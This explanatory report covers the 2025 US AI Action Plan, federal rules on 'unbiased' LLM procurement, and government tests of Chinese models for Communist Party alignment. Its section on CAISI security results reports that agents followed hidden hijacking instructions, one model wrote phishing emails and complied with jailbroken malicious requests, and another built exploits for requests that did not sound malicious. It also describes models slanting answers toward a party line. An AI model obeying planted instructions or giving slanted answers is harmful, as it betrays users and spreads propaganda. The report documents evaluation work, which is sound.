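# America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) on federal procurement and Chinese AI

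## What did the July 2025 plan and orders tell agencies to do?

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", a White House policy document of 23 July 2025, sets out what the second Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence. Three of the president's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios (science and technology), David Sacks (AI and crypto) and Marco Rubio (national security). Six months earlier, in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Donald Trump had made "global AI dominance" national policy and given their three offices 180 days to write the plan.

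The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The law firm Katten, in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, counted more than 90 federal actions across them. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described their common aim as American supremacy in a race with China. The subjects include building permits, the power grid, scientific datasets, job training, biosecurity and export controls on chips. Only a handful of the actions concern government purchases of AI or Chinese companies' models.

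Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. Executive Order 14318 speeds up federal permits for large data centers and the power equipment that feeds them. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is the only one of the three that governs what the government buys. It limits agencies to buying large language models (LLMs, the text-trained systems behind chatbots) that meet two tests, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Executive Order 14320 sets up a Commerce Department program to export American AI as complete packages, from chips to applications.

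### Recommendations, orders, memos and clauses

These documents differ considerably in how binding they are. The table shows how one idea, that the government should buy only unbiased models, appears in each of the four kinds of document that have included it.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation in the plan | The president's advisers | Nobody | "Objective" models only, 23 July 2025 |
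| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies | Executive Order 14319, the same day |
| OMB memo | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House | Agencies, in the detail of how they buy | Memo of December 2025 |
| Contract clause | The buying agency | The company that signs | Clause of the General Services Administration (GSA), in effect 19 October 2026 |

The plan lists its actions under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and an agency head who ignores one breaks no rule, even where the wording is as strong as "mandate". Executive orders do bind agencies, within limits that presidents write into them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 White House order on AI, closes with typical terms that require agencies to act within existing law and available funds and give outsiders no right to enforce the order in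 court. A citizen who thinks a federal chatbot is biased therefore cannot sue based on such an order alone. Presidents can also revoke orders at will, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI.

An OMB memo turns an executive order into instructions and deadlines for agencies, but it affects companies only through what agencies then require of them. A company first takes on an obligation to the government when it signs a contract containing the required clause, and it can lose the contract if it breaks that clause. The clause stays in the contract until the parties change it, even if the order is changed or revoked.

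Some of the plan's recommendations did not need this chain. For example, a government laboratory could test models and publish the results on its own, as the White House wanted.

### What prompted the provisions

A well-known example in the complaint about biased chatbots came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse popes, American Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers. Google apologized and paused the feature. Trump cited a case of this kind in Executive Order 14319 as evidence that developers were putting social aims ahead of accuracy.

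The worry about China had a more recent cause. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system on reasoning tests and that anyone could download for free. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Users soon noticed that R1 dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or answered in the Chinese government's terms. A cheap Chinese model might therefore become a default for programmers around the world and spread the Chinese Communist Party's views. The plan's provisions on bias and on Chinese models closely fit the Gemini and DeepSeek episodes, though the plan names neither.

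### The provisions on bias and on Chinese models

The full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI laws and policies, puts three actions under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day.)

The plan recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also recommends changing federal procurement guidelines so that the government contracts only with LLM developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan makes developers responsible for meeting this standard, but it doesn't define "objective" or say who decides whether a system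 meets the standard. Trump supplied tests for this in Executive Order 14319, issued the same day as the plan.

The remaining action is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, to study China's frontier models for signs of censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's "talking points". CAISI should publish its evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves it free to withhold some. The plan sets no purchasing rule for models that do badly.

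In the third pillar, the White House also wanted CAISI and the national security agencies to assess the vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The assessments should look for backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. They should also compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems and track how widely people adopt foreign ones. In the first pillar, the White House wanted the intelligence agencies, CAISI and others to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

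The plan's text in AGORA does not tell agencies not to buy or use Chinese models, though readers often take it for a ban. The closest it comes is in the second pillar, in a passage about permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants. That passage calls for a domestic AI computing stack "built on American products" and for energy and telecommunications infrastructure free of foreign adversaries' technology, including software. "Computing stack" could be stretched to cover a Chinese model running in an American data center, but the passage is about infrastructure and does not address which models agencies may choose.

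The purchasing rule could indirectly exclude a Chinese model, since a system trained to repeat a party's line would have trouble qualifying as objective. The White House did not make that connection in the plan. The two actions are adjacent bullets under one heading, which may be why people treat them as one.

### Open weights

The plan is more favorable to downloadable models than one might expect from a document so concerned with security. The reason is easier to see with R1 as an example.

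A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small program that runs them. Most American labs keep the files of their best models private and sell access, so the customer's text travels to the lab's computers or a cloud partner's. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Someone who uses R1 through DeepSeek's own app sends every question to DeepSeek, which stores the data in China, but someone who downloads R1 and runs it on a server in Virginia sends DeepSeek nothing. The file does not transmit data by itself, and an operator can disconnect the server from the internet.

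A downloaded model keeps the behavior it learned in training. If R1 learned to deflect questions about Tiananmen, the copy in Virginia will deflect them too, and it would also keep any hidden backdoor. Further training can change such behavior. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained R1 meant to answer the questions that the original avoided. But developers have to know about a behavior before they can train it out. Running a model in the United States addresses data leaks but not the model's behavior, so the plan's interest in testing Chinese models makes sense even for those that never run on a Chinese server.

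The White House gave four reasons in the plan for wanting good American models of this kind:

- Startups can build on them without depending on one supplier.
- Businesses and governments with sensitive data can run them in-house.
- Academics need access to a model's insides for rigorous experiments.
- Open models could become world standards in some areas of business and research, so it matters to Washington whose they are.

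The third reason is weaker than it seems, because the plan says research often relies on "the weights and training data", and developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data private. Only a fully open model, with its data and code also published, would give those researchers what they need.

The plan's measures to support open models are modest compared with its reasons for supporting them. It tells agencies to help create a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, so that universities and startups don't have to sign long leases with large cloud providers. Agencies should also give researchers more access to private computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot run by the National Science Foundation, and make that program permanent. The White House science office should publish a new research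 strategy, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications office should bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. The plan provides no budget for these measures, gives open models no preference in federal purchasing, and does not require anyone to release anything. It leaves the choice between open and closed models "fundamentally up to the developer".

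### The procurement toolbox: USAi and OneGov

The plan recommends that GSA, which runs the contracts through which many agencies buy technology, work with OMB to manage an "AI procurement toolbox." Any agency could use it to choose among several models while meeting the rules on privacy, data and transparency. Agencies should also be able to adapt the models to their own work and look up how other agencies use AI. The plan also calls for giving every federal employee whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, as far as practicable.

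In August 2025, a month after the plan, GSA launched USAi, a secure platform with chat, code generation and document summaries that is free to agencies, and presented it as direct support for the plan. Agencies can compare models from different vendors before they buy, and dashboards show them how their staff use the tools. GSA's year-end review, *AI in Action* (2025), calls this kind of trial "a central pillar" of the plan, which overstates the role of one bullet among more than 90. USAi does match that bullet's description, except that the launch announcement didn't include the catalog of other agencies' uses. GSA also prioritized conversational AI products for FedRAMP, the security approval that cloud services need before agencies can use them. In March 2026, GSA agreed to develop common tests for the models on USAi with CAISI, the office that examines Chinese models, so CAISI now also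 helps vet the models federal workers use.

USAi's free period ended in September 2026. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026), Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, pitches the service by saying that GSA does the "boring" work of purchasing and testing once and spares each agency a security authorization that can take months.

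GSA began its other route, OneGov, in April 2025, three months before the plan, to negotiate government-wide prices directly with software makers. From August 2025, AI companies used it to offer their products for almost nothing, but those offers have been running out. OpenAI moved to charging by consumption in a deal that lasts through 2028, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. In late October, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic replaced an offer of $1 per user with a 40% discount on metered use and no minimum purchase. Google was then charging 47 cents per agency under an offer due to expire on 15 November, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

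The analyst firm Gartner warned that consumption pricing makes bills hard to predict, and Wilkinson described agencies as already dependent on the promotional rates. The toolbox quickly gave federal workers access to models. Agencies will have to decide in their 2027 budgets how much to use them at the new prices.

### After the order of 29 September 2026

Fourteen months after the plan, Trump signed another order on AI, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. For now, the new term covers the same systems that the old one covers in federal law. Dickey called the immediate change linguistic in *AI by any other name?* and noted that Kratsios had 60 days to propose a statutory definition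 of the new term.

The Action Plan and Executive Order 14319 both still stand. According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the September order leaves earlier presidential actions, regulations and contracts unchanged. The alert does not name the plan or the 2025 order, so their survival is an inference from that general rule, but other evidence supports it. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still listed both among the administration's achievements. GSA issued its contract clause for language models in about the same week as the September order, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*, and put it into effect on 19 October. A search for the later history of these rules should cover "SI" as well as "AI", because Wiley Rein expects the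 new term to appear in solicitations and other procurement documents.

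## How does the "woke AI" rule judge a model, and what has it changed in contracts?

The plan calls for "objective" models. Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), added a test by allowing agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

### The two principles

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Few people would object to this goal, but every current model sometimes gets facts wrong.

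Under the ideological neutrality principle, models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them.

Under this exception, a user can still ask for a one-sided speech on gun control. A developer can also make its own judgments visible, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question). Trump told OMB to accept such disclosure as a way of complying. The duty on developers is therefore partly a disclosure rule, and a slant that would violate it if hidden may be allowed if documented. The sentence about dogmas has no such exception, and the order leaves open what happens to a model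 whose slant is fully documented.

The only ideology the order names is DEI, which it calls one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. Its description covers conduct, such as suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds. It also covers ideas, counting critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as DEI when a model "incorporates" them. A model that invents a Black Founding Father has made a factual error, but it is much less clear whether a model that summarizes the research on unconscious bias has incorporated the concept or just answered the question.

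Trump gave three examples of bias without naming the companies. The first involved Gemini's images. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The third was a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern images, but the binding part of the order covers only models that produce language.

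Trump also told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and military command systems. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model, which the order does not cap.

### OMB's memo: disclosure without a pass mark

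OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the required guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It makes neutrality a matter of paperwork by requiring agencies to get enough information from the vendor to judge compliance for themselves.

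For every LLM purchase, agencies must request at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance for a chatbot the public will use, can ask for "enhanced" disclosures. These include system prompts, content filters, the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes a reseller made to the model. An agency can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer adjusted the model to satisfy a foreign government, which are clearly relevant questions for a Chinese model. Vought advised agencies to avoid requiring model weights where possible.

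The memo applied to new solicitations immediately. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they should amend existing contracts where practicable, no later than when they extend them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules there too. Agencies need not apply the rules to models they get under a free, open-source license, but they should check such models before use. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

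The guidance contains no score that a model must reach and no list of banned models. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* described it as "relatively limited" for this reason. The contract terms are stricter. Vought told agencies to label the disclosure requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label could also expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages when a contractor knowingly misstates something material to payment.

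### One agency's version: the Energy Department

The Energy Department sent its contracting officers instructions on 8 May 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a complete contract clause that requires considerably more than OMB's minimum.

The department defines neutrality by a model's default behavior. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for this and check again every year. Where feasible, it must use "prompt-pair" tests, which compare answers to politically opposed requests. If the department finds a material failure, it sends a written notice and sets a period for repairs at the contractor's expense. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend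 functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. The contractor must impose the same terms on subcontractors at every tier.

The clause also requires tests for *demographic* bias, and the instructions require staff to consider civil rights before a purchase. Both requirements are surprising given the order's language on DEI. An agency can evidently carry out the order and still check whether a model treats groups of people differently.

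The instructions leave out the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run nearly all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department explained that the policy is too complex to apply to research and development without further guidance. This is a large gap because the laboratories do most of the department's advanced AI work.

### The GSA clause in three versions

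GSA's clause matters more than any single department's because many agencies buy through GSA's contracts. GSA published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. The agency gave companies two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to all new and existing contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main catalog of pre-negotiated deals, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). After industry objected, GSA extended the deadline, postponed the clause and published a new draft on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the two drafts. GSA issued the final version in late September, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

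| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| Ideology | Bans manipulation for dogmas, with DEI as the example | Same ban without naming DEI | No list of principles and no ban on partisan judgments |
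| Government tests | At any time, with secret benchmarks | Same, but GSA must reveal the benchmarks if it acts against a vendor for bias | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

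GSA's March draft was stricter than the president's order in one respect. It copied the order's ban on intentional partisan judgments but left out the exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily see. Under a literal reading, a contractor could have broken the clause by supplying a model built to write a campaign speech on request. The draft also barred systems from refusing requests based on the vendor's policies, but GSA dropped that term in June.

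Jenner & Block singled out the bias terms as the one area that GSA made stricter in the June draft, since a contractor could no longer cite reasonable commercial practice as a defense. GSA also listed ways bias could enter a model, such as the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. But it added written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

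In the final clause, GSA dropped most of the neutrality principle and kept most of the truth-seeking one. A contractor must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity. It must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases biased output. Will noted that the contractor must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. The clause also caps what a vendor owes for decommissioning, which makes the financial risk easier to estimate. On a $2 million order, the vendor would owe at most $500,000.

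The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its buying regulation before formal rulemaking. GSA had mentioned both routes in its notice for the June draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), Wiley Rein expected rulemaking to follow and reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November.

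The clause covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including chatbots, agents and LLM-enabled office tools. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI. It also has terms on foreign origin and control, which affect Chinese models more directly than the bias terms do.

Although GSA has retreated, the order still tells agencies to put compliance with both principles into their contracts, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add neutrality terms of its own. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the Pentagon's three templates for such terms, which its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent out on 20 October. One helps the office that wants the AI choose which disclosures to require, another gives wording for solicitations and the third gives wording for contracts. Tenaglia called compliance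 with the White House directives mandatory but let the services adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. A vendor could therefore face different definitions of neutrality at GSA, the Energy Department and each of the armed services.

### How testers measure neutrality

The Department of Energy and Vought both mention paired prompts, the most direct way to look for political bias. A tester writes the same request from two opposing sides and compares the answers. One prompt might ask for an essay in favor of voter ID laws, and the other for one against them. If the model writes three well-argued pages for one side and a hedged paragraph for the other, it has treated the sides differently, even if both answers are accurate.

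Anthropic published a test of this kind, *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, in November 2025 and released the prompts for others to use. The test had 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, analysis and humor. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models, graded the answers on *even-handedness* (whether the two answers in a pair are equally helpful and thorough), *opposing perspectives* (whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments) and *refusals* (whether the tested model declines to help).

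Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The models ranked differently on the other measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Llama 4 in 31%, and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a product today.

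Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade its own models, which could have biased the results. The company therefore repeated the grading with GPT-5, and 92% of its individual judgments about even-handedness matched Sonnet 4.5's. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. The two AI graders could still share a bias, since developers train them on much the same text.

OpenAI had tested for bias differently a month earlier, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics to look for faults such as a model stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side of an issue. From a sample of real use, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 89% on Anthropic's test, because Anthropic's prompts were all political and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics.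 A vendor could send an agency either number as its "bias evaluation".

Even a perfect paired-prompt score would not settle the main dispute, because the method measures symmetry and the order also requires truth. An accurate model should respond differently when asked for the best case that vaccines cause autism and the best case that they do not. Somebody has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and the political argument is often about that decision. Anthropic's test also covered only American politics and single exchanges, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation. The order forbids developers from intentionally introducing bias, but no test of a model's answers can establish intent.

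The government could settle some of this by publishing a test and a pass mark, but neither the order nor the memo contains them. Secret benchmarks, which GSA wanted in its drafts, prevent developers from training a model to pass the test, but they also prevent vendors from checking in advance whether their products comply.

### The arguments over the rule

The administration defends the rule by distinguishing between regulating AI and buying it. Trump wrote in the White House order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. This argument has some merit, since any large customer may specify what it wants, and a benefits office needs a chatbot that gets the facts right and doesn't lecture people. The Gemini images also showed that a developer's attempt to correct for one bias can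 produce plain errors.

The argument is weaker where the specification affects more than the government's own use. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer has good reason to sell much the same model to everyone. If it changes the training to keep federal customers, the public gets the changed model too. Because the order allows for disclosure and OMB focuses on documents, developers face less pressure to change their training, but some pressure remains.

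Civil-liberties groups have focused on the rule's vagueness. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told Will that bias is a significant problem and that the government should test models for it. But she objected to putting "unsolicited ideological content" in the same sentence, since officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over any content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) similarly said that an administration with a political agenda could interpret "objectivity" broadly. He still considered the final clause better balanced than the drafts, with less room for "political weaponization". The two groups had joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn in a letter against the earlier wording.

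The order names only DEI as an ideology and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the suspect concepts. This one-sided definition makes a phrase like "unsolicited ideological content" more worrying for vendors. A cautious developer might train a model to avoid evidence of discrimination altogether, which would itself violate the truth-seeking principle. OMB and GSA both later dropped the reference to DEI, which suggests that officials found the general wording easier to defend or apply.

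Vendors mostly argued about how much control they have over a model. In its comment on the June draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that companies that only operate or resell a model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform liable for everything a third party's probabilistic system does. This is the vendors' strongest point, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and a reseller usually cannot retrain it.

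GSA largely accepted that argument when it replaced "ensure" with "reasonable efforts". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. She told Will that the changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the order's requirement is. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but still feared that parts of the clause would keep companies out of the federal market.

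The disclosure duties are easier to defend than the neutrality standard, and people who don't share the order's view of DEI can support them too. A vendor's bias tests and system prompts are as useful to an official worried about racial discrimination as to one worried about "woke" answers. But OMB's minimum mostly covers documents that developers already publish. An agency has to ask for the more useful disclosures, and a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

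GSA removed Anthropic from federal programs in early 2026 after the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military and surveillance uses of its models. This is the best-known removal of an AI vendor from federal programs, but it did not come from the "woke AI" rule. GSA's clause and the Pentagon's templates date only from October, so agencies have had little time to enforce either. They may also rarely need to, because federal agencies can generally end a commercial contract for their own convenience, and GSA's final clause lets them suspend a model at any time. An official who dislikes a model's politics could use either power without having to prove that the model was biased.

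## What did government tests of Chinese models for Communist Party alignment find?

In tests that the US government's CAISI published in September and December 2025, Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's line more often than American models did. They did so mostly when the question was in Chinese, and even then most of the party's claims did not appear in their answers. CAISI's three evaluations from May to July 2026 cover ability, hacking, security and cost, but include no score for party alignment.

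American officials had started testing Chinese models before the Action Plan told CAISI to do so. In early July 2025, Reuters described a memo about a joint testing effort by the State and Commerce Departments. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* reported that officials were giving the models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and scoring the answers. Profit (2025) reported that they had recently tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese models were more likely than American ones to support Beijing's positions, such as its territorial claims in the South China Sea, and newer versions showed more signs of censorship.

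### The party-narrative test

CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and presented it as a response to the Action Plan. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and 13 of these measured performance.

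The test for Communist Party narratives had four steps. The number and subjects of the questions come from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and the scoring rule comes from CAISI's later evaluation of another Chinese model.

1. The testers put 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to the models, in English and in Chinese.
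2. They linked the questions to party narratives, meaning claims that match the official line and that the testers judge inaccurate or misleading.
3. A grader marked which of those claims each answer agreed with.
4. CAISI averaged the share of claims that a model agreed with across all the questions.

If a question about 1989 has four party claims attached and a model's answer agrees with one of them, that answer scores 25%. If the next answer agrees with none, the average falls to 12.5%. CAISI does not specify in its public summaries whether people or another model graded the answers. It used model graders, which can have their own biases, for some of its 2026 safety tests.

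CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 aligned with the party's talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. The fourfold difference fits V3.1's Chinese answers (12% against 3%), but in English the ratio is closer to two.

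These are averages, and a model is probably much more likely to repeat the party line when asked about Tiananmen Square than about trade. The score also counts only agreement with the party line, so a model that refuses to discuss the massacre, or leaves out the killings, would presumably score as well as one that answers fully. CAISI nonetheless presents the score as a measure of censorship.

The test may be better at catching what China specialists call guidance. In February 2025, China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, argued that people in Silicon Valley were looking for the wrong thing in DeepSeek. Since 1989 the party has aimed at "guiding public opinion", which includes deleting unwanted information but goes well beyond it. Users are less likely to notice the party's framing of an event in a fluent answer than to notice a refusal.

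### The security and cost results

CAISI's other headline findings on DeepSeek do not concern ideology. One involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In one set of tests, Daily Security Review reported, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, compared with none for the leading American model. This is evidence of weak defenses, not of loyalty to Beijing, because a hijacked agent follows instructions from whoever planted them.

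R1-0528 also responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that CAISI picked because it performed similarly to V3.1, was on average 35% cheaper. CAISI acknowledged the limits of this comparison.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model's answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same share as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its answers agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

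CAISI enlarged its set of questions and narratives after testing V3.1, and it warned that this 26% is not comparable with V3.1's 12%.

Kimi will only occasionally repeat the party line to a federal employee who asks about Chinese politics in English, but it will do so much more often for an analyst who works in Chinese or a Chinese American who uses the model in their first language, so an English-only test would have missed most of the problem.

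### The 2026 evaluations

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly evaluated Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, and published the results on 23 July 2026. They tested only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

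Six days earlier, CAISI had published its results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, but attacks that CAISI developed by automated search succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build working exploits when the request did not sound malicious.

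In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

Two of the most quoted findings from 2025 are out of date as general statements about Chinese models, because V4 Pro usually cost less than its American counterpart and GLM-5.2 resisted the standard hijacking attacks. But in June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still repeated the 12-times figure in *Red Lines* (2026) as a fact about "DeepSeek-based agents."

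None of these three evaluations updates the finding on party narratives. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for them. He also wrote that one head of CAISI lost the job after four days in April and that the next resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports".

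CAISI may still be testing models for Communist Party alignment without publishing the scores, since the plan calls for publication only "as appropriate". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives CAISI's new name, the center's official mission still includes assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. NIST also lists a later publication about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

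### What independent testers found

Researchers outside the US government have found a similar pattern using different methods. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the security firm Promptfoo asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions in January 2025 and got propaganda answers on sensitive subjects. By June, data from the nonprofit SpeechMap showed that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released. It tended to answer political questions with template responses styled like state media, according to China Media Project (2025). CAISI also singled out R1-0528 in its tests.

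Some of the slant extends to subjects beyond China. The Center for European Policy Analysis described an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, with vague remarks about international concern, then added, unasked, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue." An audit by Policy Genome found that DeepSeek's answers about the war varied with the language of the question, but it used only seven questions, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

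The same model can do well on one test and badly on another, so a buyer who sees only one score can be badly misled. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) gave Z.ai's GLM-5 a score of 96 out of 100 for resisting harms such as propaganda and political manipulation, but 0 for resisting revisionist accounts of history.

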